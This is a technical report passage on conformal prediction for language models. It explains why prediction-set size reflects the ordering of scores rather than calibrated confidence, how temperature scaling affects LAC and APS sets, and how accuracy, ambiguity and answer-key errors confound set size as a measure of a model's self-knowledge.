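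Averaging over all cut-offs removes this blind spot. With the best sets, an answer with probability p adds min(1, p/λ) to the expected loss. The integral of this from λ = 0 to λ = 1 is p − p ln p. Adding up over the answers gives 1 plus the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which is the average of −ln p. Zhang and Bates use this to prove an exact formula for Shannon mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y:

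I(X; Y) = ∫₀¹ I_λ(X; Y) dλ.

Here I_λ is how much knowing X reduces the lowest achievable loss at a given λ. By the same calculation, if a model builds sets from its own probabilities, even if they are wrong, its loss averaged over all λ is one plus its log loss. Log loss therefore reflects the model's behaviour at every cut-off, while set size at 90% coverage depends on its behaviour near one of them.

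Zhang and Bates then ask how much smaller the sets become when a predictor receives extra information, such as the fine detail missing from a blurred photograph. Let Δ be the reduction in average set size at the same coverage target. Use the subscript 1 for the predictor without the extra information and 2 for the predictor with it, and let δ be the second predictor's miss rate minus the first's. Their bound is

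I_λ₂ − D₂ + δ/λ₂ ≤ Δ ≤ I_λ₁ + D₁ + δ/λ₁,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the probability cut-offs that calibration produces in the two cases. The terms with δ shrink on average as the calibration set grows. If the probabilities are also correct, both divergences are zero, and the reduction in set size lies between the values of the information at the two cut-offs. Extra information then can't make the sets larger on average. With incorrect probabilities it can, if the cost of misusing the information exceeds its value.

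Degraded information, such as a noisy copy of a detail, can't reduce set size by more than the original does if the probabilities are correct and there is enough calibration data. Zhang and Bates warn that it may appear to do so when data is finite or the model is flawed. For APS, the bounds are looser because they involve coverage on individual inputs, which more calibration data does not generally even out.

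They checked these results in 11 classification settings, none of which involved language models. They knew the true probabilities for the three synthetic datasets but had to substitute the model's own probabilities for the real ones, so the results on real data support the theory without strictly testing it. On both kinds of data, departures from the bounds shrank as the samples grew.

Another experiment shows that set size, Shannon information and accuracy can conflict. Zhang and Bates compared criteria for choosing input features one at a time in a synthetic problem with 40 possible answers. The figures are averages over the selection steps, at 90% coverage.

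| Criterion for choosing features | Average set size | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in LAC set size | 2.24 | 75.0% |
| Shannon information | 2.45 | 76.7% |
| Gain in accuracy | 3.61 | 76.8% |

The features that gave the most accurate top answers produced sets more than 60% larger than the features chosen for set size did. The true probabilities in this problem had a long tail of unlikely answers, which affects set size at high coverage much more than it affects the top answer. The gap was far smaller on real data. In a letter recognition task, for instance, sets averaged 2.75 answers with features chosen for set size and 2.88 with features chosen for accuracy.

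### How much uncertainty a small set leaves

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct reason why small sets need informative scores. It treats a prediction set like the output of a list decoder, which in communication theory turns a noisy message into a short list of possible originals. If the list is short and usually contains the right answer, someone who has the list needs little more information to identify that answer.

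Their bound follows Fano's inequality, which relates errors to remaining uncertainty. For large calibration sets and an error rate below one half, it is approximately

H(Y | X) ≤ h(α) + α × E[log(K − |C|), given a miss] + (1 − α) × E[log |C|, given no miss].

H(Y | X) is the entropy of the right answer given the input, K is the number of options and |C| is the set size. The first term, h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α), is the uncertainty about whether the set contains the right answer. The other terms cover the uncertainty about which answer is right when it is outside or inside the set.

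For four options and 90% coverage, and with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits, the bound is as follows.

| Size of every set | Upper bound on remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 bits |
| 2 | 1.47 bits |
| 3 | 1.90 bits |

If four options start out equally likely, their entropy is 2 bits, so sets of two at 90% coverage guarantee that the input removes at least about half a bit of uncertainty. The argument also holds if X is only the signals from which the procedure computes its scores. Small sets at the target coverage then prove that these signals carry information about the answer, whatever method produced them.

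When only the average set size is known, Correia and colleagues give a looser upper bound on the remaining uncertainty. For an average of two options, the bound is about 1.7 bits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged roughly two options on MMLU, and that average alone guarantees a reduction of only about 0.3 bits. The actual reduction could be much larger.

Correia and colleagues also measured how extra information changes set size. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories that fall into 20 broader groups, and a coverage target of 99%. Giving the classifier the correct group for every image cut the average LAC set size from 19.7 categories to 10.3. Giving it the group for only 30% of images cut the average to 15.7.

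However, set size alone was a poor training signal. Networks trained from scratch to minimise the bound above, in which set size is the only thing the network can improve, produced sets averaging 40.3 categories on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.7 for networks trained with ordinary log loss. Training with a version of the bound that also used the model's probabilities reduced the average to 14.6.

### From comparing scores to comparing models

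These results compare different scores on the same distribution of questions and answers, or different inputs to a predictor. Researchers can compare scores within a single language model. For example, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, keep the model and its candidate answers fixed and change only the score that ranks them. Comparing two language models goes beyond these results, because the models may differ in what they know as well as in how well their scores track their errors.

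Part of Zhang and Bates's argument still applies. Suppose models A and B answer the same questions with the same coverage, but A's sets are larger on average. At A's cut-off, the expected loss of A's sets is the lowest achievable loss plus A's divergence, and the expected loss of B's sets is at least the lowest achievable loss. Because coverage is the same, the penalties for misses are equal, so the difference in average set size is at most A's divergence. If A's sets are half an option larger on average, mistakes in A's probabilities add at least half an option to its expected loss.

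For exam questions, though, this adds little information beyond the set sizes. Each question normally has one settled answer, so the true conditional probability is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The best set contains only the right answer and has a loss of 1. A's divergence is then its average set size plus its penalty for misses, minus 1. This total doesn't separate the options A keeps because it lacks knowledge of the subject from those it keeps because its score identifies its errors poorly.

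The ideal score for these questions is an answer key. At 90% coverage, it would return the right answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, for an average size of 0.9. A model whose sets are larger on average may still be perfectly aware of the limits of its knowledge.

A more suitable standard for self-knowledge replaces the question x with the model's own signals, such as its list of option probabilities. Among all the questions on which a model gives 0.45, 0.41, 0.10 and 0.04, its first choice is right some share of the time, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. By Vovk and colleagues' theorem, the best score these signals allow orders options by how often they are right when the model produces those signals. Set size still depends on knowledge of the subject, because a model that can answer most of the questions will have smaller sets than one that can't, even if both use their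 signals perfectly.

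## Set size depends on the order of scores, not on calibrated confidence

A conformal procedure uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a researcher replaces every score s with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function. The order stays the same, so the threshold still comes from the same calibration question and changes from q to g(q). Since g(s) ≤ g(q) exactly when s ≤ q, every set contains the same answers as before.

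*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, credits this observation to a 2008 tutorial by Shafer and Vovk. In *Conformal Prediction without Nonconformity Scores*, Hanselle, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025) conclude that a conformal predictor only needs to determine which of two examples fits better, and they build predictors that learn from such comparisons. The comparisons include answers to different questions as well as answers to the same question.

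### Same sets, different confidence

Suppose a model gives the near-certain, split and flat questions the same option probabilities as before, but is badly overconfident. An option with a stated probability of p is right with probability 0.6p + 0.1, so the model is right only 64% of the time when it is 90% confident. A researcher makes a corrected copy that reports 0.6p + 0.1 instead of p. The corrected probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and with four options they still add up to one.

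| Question | Overconfident model | Corrected copy | LAC set size at α = 0.2 (both) | LAC set size at α = 0.1 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Split | 0.45, 0.41, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.37, 0.35, 0.16, 0.12 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.28, 0.22, 0.19 | 0 | 4 |

The correction turns each LAC score s into 0.6s + 0.3, which keeps the scores in the same order. With the nine calibration questions from earlier, the probability cut-off moves from 0.40 to 0.34 at α = 0.2 and from 0.15 to 0.19 at α = 0.1, and the sets stay the same. Log loss does reflect the improvement, with the average on the near-certain question falling from 1.31 to 1.05. Even a copy that gave every option a confidence between 99% and 100%, in the same order, would produce these sets.

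The APS sets could change, however. The correction turns each APS score into 0.6 times the old score plus 0.1 times the option's rank within its question, so two options with equal scores but different ranks end up with different scores. Correcting the probabilities is sure to keep the sets the same only if it applies the same increasing function to every score.

### Why temperature scaling can change the sets

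Temperature scaling is probably the most common way to calibrate a neural network. It divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, chosen on held-out data so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy as closely as possible. An option's probability p becomes p^(1/T) divided by the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options for that question. This makes the probabilities more even if T is above 1 and less even if T is below 1.

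Options within a question keep their order, so the model's top answer never changes. But the divisor differs between questions, so options from different questions can change order. At T = 0.5, the flat question's first choice rises from 0.35 to 0.45 and overtakes the split question's second choice, which rises only from 0.41 to 0.44.

*On training locally adaptive CP* (2023) also distinguishes a single increasing function applied to all inputs, which leaves the sets unchanged, from functions that vary with the input, which may change them. Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, uses the second kind to make coverage more even. His method replaces each score with the probability, given the question, that the right answer's score is no higher. Each set still contains the best-scoring candidates for its question, but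 may include more or fewer of them. Applying this method to the LAC score, with the model's own probabilities, gives exactly the APS score, so APS is a question-by-question rescaling of LAC.

The next table shows how temperature affects average set sizes for the three example questions at exactly 90% coverage, if the original probabilities are the true ones. The averages are calculated as in the earlier comparison of scores.

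| Temperature | LAC | APS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too sharp) | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| 1 (correct probabilities) | 2.20 | 2.47 |
| 2 (too soft) | 2.20 | 2.47 |

The LAC sizes stay the same because the options that change places are all on the same side of the cut-off. Sharpening to T = 0.5 turns correct probabilities into wrong ones, yet the APS sets shrink because the near-certain question loses its second option, which is right 5% of the time. The split question's third option, which is right 10% of the time, makes up the lost coverage by appearing in 90% of that question's sets instead of 40%.

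### Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers have often applied temperature scaling before building APS sets, assuming that better-calibrated probabilities give better sets. Two studies tested this, mostly on image classifiers. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100. Of 10,000 held-out images, they used 2,000 to fit the calibration method, 2,000 to set the conformal threshold and 6,000 for testing. They repeated the experiment 20 times. They measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

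Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 8.79 to 3.62 percentage points, but at α = 0.1 the average APS set grew from 4.91 to 6.69 categories. Accuracy stayed at 77% and coverage at 90%. Five other calibration methods also reduced the error and enlarged the sets. Mixup, which trains the network on blended images, had the lowest calibration error (2.96) and the largest sets (12.5). Temperature scaling had the second-lowest error of the six methods but the smallest sets, so better calibration did not always mean larger sets.

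With LAC, Xi and colleagues found no clear relation between temperature scaling and set size. Scaling raised the average set size from 2.23 to 2.34 categories for one network, but lowered it from 1.88 to 1.83 for another and from 1.68 to 1.65 for a third.

They explain the APS result by proving that lowering the temperature raises APS scores, then deriving an upper bound on the average set size that falls as the scores rise. This explanation is incomplete because the threshold is set from scores that also rise, and because an upper bound can fall while the average size stays the same. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) makes a similar point about the threshold. Subtracting a constant from every score lowers the threshold but leaves the sets unchanged.

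Dabah and Tirer prove that softening lowers the total probability of the top few options on any image, and therefore lowers the APS threshold. The totals tend to fall further on typical images, where one option dominates, than on the hard images that determine the threshold. Typical images then need more options to reach the threshold, so their sets grow. The proof that totals fall further on typical images covers only small changes in the probabilities, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't establish it in general.

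Their experiments used six combinations of network and dataset, with 100 random splits of the data for each. APS sets grew in all six, while the average size of LAC sets changed by at most 0.07. The table shows three of the combinations at a 90% coverage target, before and after temperature scaling. The last column shows how far coverage was from 90%, in percentage points, averaged over the 5% of categories where it was furthest off.

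| Network and dataset | Temperature | LAC size | APS size | APS coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

The larger APS sets had more even coverage across categories, so they were not worse in every respect. The effect on size almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the network was 94.6% accurate and its top answer alone was nearly always enough. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger sets, about half kept the same size, and a small minority got smaller ones, so a few outliers don't explain the growth.

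Later work on images fits this pattern. *LATA* (2026), which tests medical vision-language models, reports that LAC set sizes varied little at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4, while APS set sizes grew with temperature. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that the effect on set size depends on whether calibration softens or sharpens the probabilities. In most of these studies, calibration enlarges APS sets because the networks were overconfident and their probabilities had to be softened. Calibrating an underconfident network would sharpen its probabilities, which should tend to make its APS sets smaller.

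### Evidence from language models

Xi and colleagues also tested two older language models, BERT and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which they fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. To make the sets smaller, they replaced ordinary temperature scaling with a method that chooses the temperature at which the threshold and the right answers' APS scores are closest together. At α = 0.1, GPT-Neo's average APS set on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, shrank from 3.17 to 2.18 categories, and BERT's on news articles shrank from 2.11 to 1.89. The same method reduced an image transformer's average set on ImageNet from 14.6 categories to 2.3. Changing the temperature gave the models no new information about their inputs and left their top answers the same.

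Kotla and Kotla did something similar for next-token prediction, where the candidates are possible next pieces of text. They tried five temperatures between 0.05 and 1 and chose 0.1, which gave the smallest average set at 89.7% coverage. In both experiments, temperatures were chosen for their effect on set size, so the results show that APS sizes for language models are sensitive to temperature but don't directly test whether calibrating a language model enlarges its sets.

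Recent language models provide more direct evidence for LAC. Doula and Mühlhäuser mainly studied what happens when the settings change after calibration, but they also report set sizes for thresholds recalculated at each temperature. For all eight of their models, the average LAC set at a temperature of 0.5 was within 0.07 options of the average over temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, both on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and on MMLU-Pro. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, for example, the figures were 6.17 and 6.16 options. Averaging over temperatures could hide changes in opposite directions, but large shifts seem unlikely because the results are so consistent across models. We can't use set sizes this stable to tell which temperature gives the most accurate confidence.

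### What set size measures

If confidence levels don't determine the size of LAC sets, what does? The answer is discrimination, and for set size averaged over all error rates the relationship is exact. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower nonconformity score than a randomly chosen wrong option, which will usually belong to another question. With K options per question, unlimited calibration data and no ties,

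average set size over all error rates = 1/2 + (K − 1)(1 − A).

The right answer adds 1/2 to the average set size, because coverage averages 1/2 as the error rate runs from 0 to 1. Picking an error rate at random is the same as using the score of a random right answer as the threshold. Each of the K − 1 wrong options therefore stays in the set with probability 1 − A, where A is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong option. With four options, the average set size is 2 if the scores are random (A = 1/2) and falls to 1/2 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong option (A = 1).

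A depends only on the order of the scores, so the overconfident model and its corrected copy have the same A under LAC. LAC and APS can order the same model's options differently, so A can change with the experimenter's choice of score. Softening an image classifier's probabilities can therefore weaken the discrimination of its APS scores while hardly affecting that of its LAC scores. If two models differ in APS set size, part of the difference may come from how sharp their probabilities are.

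A also counts every wrong option, including those that the model would never choose. Self-knowledge, as defined earlier, concerns only the answers that a model gives. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measures self-knowledge separately from set size. It ranks questions by the gap between the model's two highest log-scores and calculates the error rate among the most confident 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of questions.

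### Does the stated number have to be right?

On one view, only the order of the confidence scores matters for deciding when to trust an answer. Someone who has time to check only a fifth of a model's answers should check the least confident fifth, and these are the same answers under any rescaling that keeps the order. If the order is good, wrong confidence levels are also easy to correct by measuring how often answers at each level are right on held-out questions. Poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to correct, because no rescaling can separate answers that have the same confidence.

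The opposing view is that honest uncertainty also requires the stated number to be right. The best argument for it concerns decisions about single answers. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and acting on a wrong answer costs $5, so that acting without checking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 20%. On the near-certain question, the overconfident model reports a 10% chance of error, so acting appears to have an expected cost of $0.50. The real chance of error is 36%, so the expected cost is $1.80 and the user should have checked. The corrected copy would have led the user to check, even though it ranks the answers in the same order and produces identical LAC sets.

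The repair also requires held-out questions that resemble the new ones, as does conformal prediction. In the tests by Kadavath and colleagues, calibration on new tasks was often poor, and a user with a single unfamiliar question may have no data for correcting the model's confidence.

The order of a model's scores is enough for choosing which answers to check. Self-knowledge here means that ordering, so set size can in principle provide evidence of it. Acting on a single stated probability also requires calibration, and small sets are not evidence of calibration. Dabah and Tirer treat calibrated confidence and prediction sets as complementary and recommend a separate temperature for each when using APS. A system built this way could show users a well-calibrated confidence next to a set computed from much sharper probabilities.

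## Knowing the answer and knowing whether one knows it

A language model's prediction sets also shrink when it knows more answers, whether or not it can tell which ones it knows. This is the main objection to treating set size as a measure of self-knowledge. Psychologists have the same problem when they study people. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that the same person will seem better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on an easy task than on a hard one.

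### Three invented models

Three hypothetical models show how far accuracy and self-knowledge can diverge. All three answer four-option questions and use the LAC score. Calibration data are unlimited, and random tie-breaking makes coverage exact.

- Model A is right on 90% of questions and equally confident on all of them. It gives its top answer a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly.
- Model B knows 60% of the answers for certain and gives them a probability of 1. On the other 40% of questions it gives every option 0.25 and guesses. A quarter of the guesses are right, so its accuracy is 60% + 10% = 70%.
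- Model C is right on 70% of questions and equally confident on all of them, with 0.70 for its top answer and 0.10 for each of the others.

All three are perfectly calibrated, but only B has any self-knowledge. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of hypothetical models to criticise measures of calibration.

At α = 0.1, the sets have to contain the right answer to 90% of the questions.

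- A's top answers already do this, so every set contains one answer and the average size is 1.0.
- B's certain answers cover 60% of questions. The other 30 points have to come from the 40% of questions on which it guesses, so the sets must contain the right answer on three quarters of those. The four options tie, so the procedure keeps each of them three quarters of the time, which is three options on average. The overall average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.
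- C's top answers cover 70% of questions. The right answer is one of the other three options on 30% of questions, and the sets must catch two thirds of these cases. C's scores don't show which questions they are, so the procedure keeps each of the other three options two thirds of the time on every question. The average size is 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3.0.

At α = 0.05, A's sets must include the correct answer for half of the questions A gets wrong, so they keep each of the other three options half the time and average 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5 options. B's sets must include it for 35 of every 40 questions on which B guesses, or seven eighths, so they average 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 × 7/8 = 2.0. C's sets must include it for five sixths of the questions C gets wrong, so they average 1 + 3 × 5/6 = 3.5.

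| Model | Accuracy | Can tell which answers it knows | Size at α = 0.1 | Size at α = 0.05 | Size averaged over all error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | No | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 70% | Yes | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| C | 70% | No | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.10 |

B and C are equally accurate, and B's sets are much smaller entirely because B can tell which answers it knows. Ye and colleagues, who rank language models by set size, motivate their benchmark with a similar case, in which two students choose the same answers in an exam but differ in how certain they are.

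A and B illustrate the objection. At α = 0.1, A has the smaller sets even though it has no self-knowledge. It makes exactly as many errors as the user allows, so it doesn't have to identify them. Complete self-knowledge would not make its sets any smaller. A model that knew the answers to about 87% of the questions for certain and guessed on the rest would also be right 90% of the time, and its sets would also average 1.0 options. The difference appears only at α = 0.05, where this model's sets would average 1.2 options and A's average 2.5.

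The order of A and B reverses at an error rate of about 6.9% because A must add many more options than B for the same gain in coverage. Each option A adds to a set has only a 1 in 30 chance of being right, so A must add 0.30 options per question to gain a percentage point of coverage. B adds options only where it is guessing, and each of those has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, so B needs only 0.04. The number of options needed per point doesn't measure self-knowledge by itself, since it is 0.10 for C, which has no more self-knowledge than A.

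Averaging over all error rates avoids the choice of α but not the confounding with accuracy. A still comes out slightly ahead of B.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Prediction sets can also be large because the questions are ambiguous. Researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the target itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a "perfect model" cannot resolve the ambiguity in a question.

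Set size cannot show whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the questions are vague. Suppose that 40% of the questions in a test are so vague that the answer key could name any of the four options, and that a model knows the answers to all the others. This model gives 0.25 to each option on the vague questions and 1 to the right answer on the rest, so its probabilities, accuracy and sets are identical to B's. Teaching B the facts it lacks would shrink its sets, but no amount of teaching would shrink this model's sets.

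Both models have self-knowledge in the sense used here, because they have low confidence in the answers that are likely to be counted wrong. But a difference in set sizes between two tests could reflect only how carefully people wrote the questions. When models answer the same questions, the ambiguity is at least the same for each.

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of conformal measures, which they describe as summaries of total uncertainty. One such measure is the error rate at which a prediction set shrinks to a single answer. In a controlled experiment, this rate approached a value above zero when the right answers varied at random, even for a predictor with the true probabilities and unlimited calibration data. It was zero only when each input had one fixed right answer.

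Experts often disagree about which class a radio galaxy belongs to. For *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) therefore collected labels from eight astronomers for 1,256 images and used the spread of opinion in the calibration. They note that ambiguous labels and a model that generalises poorly both enlarge the sets, and that their method can't separate the two effects. They also cite Hagos and Lundström, who compared set sizes with human annotations of ambiguous images and found weak or very weak correlations. Large sets therefore seem to be a poor guide to which inputs people find ambiguous.

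*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that common measures of a language model's uncertainty work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. The measures rise when a question has several valid answers, even if the model's response is correct. They stay too low when a question is ambiguous, because the model picks one reading and answers with apparent confidence.

If the same happens with multiple-choice questions, the effect on set size could be large. Suppose a model knows all the facts, but 20% of the questions have two equally defensible answers and the key lists one of them at random. If the model splits its probability evenly between the two, its average set size is 1.1 at α = 0.05. If it instead puts all its probability on one answer to every question, it is marked wrong on 10% of them, so it behaves like A and averages 2.5. Its sets grow as much on the clear questions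 as on the ambiguous ones because its scores don't distinguish them.

Detecting ambiguity from a model's answers is also unreliable. Some methods reword a question and check whether the answers change. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers can disagree when the interpretations are equivalent and agree when they differ. Even so, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about ambiguity improved the prediction of errors from uncertainty for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested, though part of the method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

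A wrong answer key has much the same effect as a model committing to one reading of an ambiguous question. The coverage guarantee applies to the answers marked correct in the calibration data. When labels are chosen by vote, as Walls and colleagues point out, it applies to the winning label, which may not be the true one. If a model is right and certain on every question but 10% of the key is wrong, its recorded results will match Model A's.

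The damage from wrong keys depends on how their share compares with α. Suppose a model is always right and certain, and the errors in the key fall evenly on the other options. At α = 0.05, its sets average 1.0 options if 5% of the key is wrong, 1.5 if 6% is wrong and 2.5 if 10% is wrong. The error allowance absorbs wrong keys up to 5%. Beyond that, the procedure has to cover some of them, which it can do only by adding options to every set.

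Cacioli's own results on open-ended trivia questions show how much marking can matter. Of the answers that people judged correct, an automatic marker missed 53% from one model and 26% from another, because it failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences. Better marking raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and moved it from first to third of four models in how much its confidence revealed about its errors. An apparent tendency for less accurate models to have more informative confidence largely disappeared.

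### Comparing models at equal accuracy

The most direct way to control for accuracy is to compare set sizes only between models that answer the same share of the same questions correctly, like B and C. The error rate α also has to be below the share of questions the models get wrong. Otherwise the sets can be equally small with and without self-knowledge, as they are at α = 0.1 for the two models that are 90% accurate.

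Comparing the set sizes of equally accurate models shows which has more self-knowledge only if the models are equally good at ruling out wrong options. Suppose a fourth invented model, D, is right 70% of the time and always gives its first two choices probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. When its top answer is wrong, its second choice is always right. D's probabilities don't indicate which of its top answers are wrong, but at α = 0.1 it only needs to add its second choice two thirds of the time. Its average set size is therefore 1.67, smaller than the 1.8 of B, which is equally accurate.

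Few pairs of language models will happen to be equally accurate. Psychologists can adjust the difficulty of a task until everyone performs equally well, and Fleming and Lau list this among the ways to control for performance. Researchers could do the same with language models by giving the more accurate model harder questions, but then the two models would no longer face the same ambiguities or errors in the answer key. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a review of clinical studies, also notes an argument that equalising performance inflates estimates of people's metacognitive ability.

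### Keeping only the order within each question

Another control compares a model with itself by replacing each option's score with its rank within the question, as in the rank score described earlier, and breaking ties at random. This keeps the model's order of preference among the options but removes differences in confidence between questions. The reduction in set size from using the full scores instead of the ranks then measures how much the comparison between questions contributes.

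For both B and C, the top-ranked option is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so C's set sizes are the baseline for B. At α = 0.1, B's sets average 1.2 fewer options than this baseline. The table gives the results for all four models at α = 0.05, which is below every model's error rate.

| Model | Size with full scores | Size with ranks only | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
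| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| D | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |

The saving correctly identifies B as the only model with self-knowledge, even though D has smaller sets and A is more accurate. For the near-certain, split and flat questions from earlier, the saving at 90% coverage is 2.73 − 2.20 = 0.53 options.

Using this difference to measure self-knowledge is this report's proposal, not an established method. The nearest precedent is *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), which compares conformal sets with sets that always contain a model's top k answers. It notes that well-designed conformal sets are smaller on average at the same coverage because their size can vary with the model's uncertainty.

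The saving depends on accuracy, because identifying a model's errors saves little when it makes few of them. A saving close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a very accurate model lacks self-knowledge, unless α is well below its error rate. The saving also depends on whether the score is LAC or APS. It can be negative if the model tends to be most confident where it is wrong.

A positive saving doesn't prove that the model can identify its wrong answers, either. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives its top answer a probability of 0.70 on every question. On half of the questions, it gives one alternative the remaining 0.30, and on the other half, it gives each of the three alternatives 0.10. If these probabilities are correct, the sets at α = 0.05 average 2.5 options with the full scores and 3.0 with ranks only. The full scores save half an option because they distinguish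 questions with one plausible alternative from those with three, even though the model is equally confident in its top answer on every question.

### Separating right top answers from wrong ones

The third control ignores prediction sets and uses only the models' top answers. It measures the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This probability is called the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The figure of about 86% that Kadavath and colleagues obtained for P(IK) on trivia was an AUROC. Models A, C and D all score 0.5, which is chance, and B scores 0.93.

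B's AUROC is below 1 because some of its guesses are right. Fleming and Lau explain that nobody can recognise a lucky guess as a right answer, so confidence can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The number of lucky guesses depends on how much the model knows. If B knew only 20% of the answers for certain and guessed on the other 80%, it could still tell exactly which answers it knew, but its AUROC would fall to 0.75. The AUROC therefore doesn't depend on the lower-ranked options, but it still depends partly on accuracy.

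Experiments on people show that it is hard to measure metacognition separately from task performance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on two-choice tasks and found that many depended strongly on task performance. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that none of the measures then in use was independent of it.

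One common correction compares performance on the task with the information in the confidence ratings. In a two-choice task, d′ measures how well someone tells the two categories apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the confidence ratings use all the information that was available for the answer. If it is 0.7, 30% of that information was lost, according to Fleming and Lau.

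*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so all three models had considerable self-knowledge but lost some of the available information.

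Unlike the ratio, AUROC closely followed performance on the task (its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9). For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC varied significantly from task to task, while the ratio did not. The two measures could also rank the same two results in opposite orders. For example, Mistral had a higher ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC, in line with its lower d′.

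The ratio is harder to justify outside two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean say that researchers can apply it to other questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, but that some of its assumptions may then fail. Cacioli argues that this relabelling pushes the ratio towards 1 for open-ended questions, because both quantities in the ratio then come from the same table of confidence and correctness. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the ratio this way.

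Cacioli used an information measure that calculates how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is removed by the model's confidence, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In tests of four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Base had the lowest accuracy (47.8%) but the most informative confidence (0.30), while Gemma-2-9B had the highest accuracy (62.7%) but the least informative confidence (0.15). On a second set of questions, accuracy and informativeness had no rank correlation.

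This measure suits multiple-choice questions with any number of options, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. B scores 0.63 and the version of B that knows only 20% of the answers scores 0.33, even though both can tell exactly which answers they know. The gap again comes from lucky guesses, which make up a larger share of the second model's right answers. Comparing models of similar accuracy is therefore still useful, even with a measure that ignores prediction sets.

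All of these controls also depend on the marking being correct. The model that is always right and certain, but is marked against a key with 10% errors, has an AUROC of 0.5 and a saving of zero, because its confidence can't show which answers the key will reject. It therefore looks like a model without self-knowledge. Only checking the marking can correct this. Even after Cacioli improved the automatic marker, people who reviewed a sample of its decisions found that 18.4% of the answers it still rejected were right. This share was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others.

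## A benchmark that ranks language models by set size

Researchers first used prediction sets to separate one language model's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, and later to rank models against each other. Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects, calibrating within each subject using the LAC score and averaging the results over 100 random splits. At 90% coverage, the average set ranged from 2.4 options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic, where the sets were about as large as those of a system that ignores the question. Sets were generally larger in subjects where the model was less accurate.

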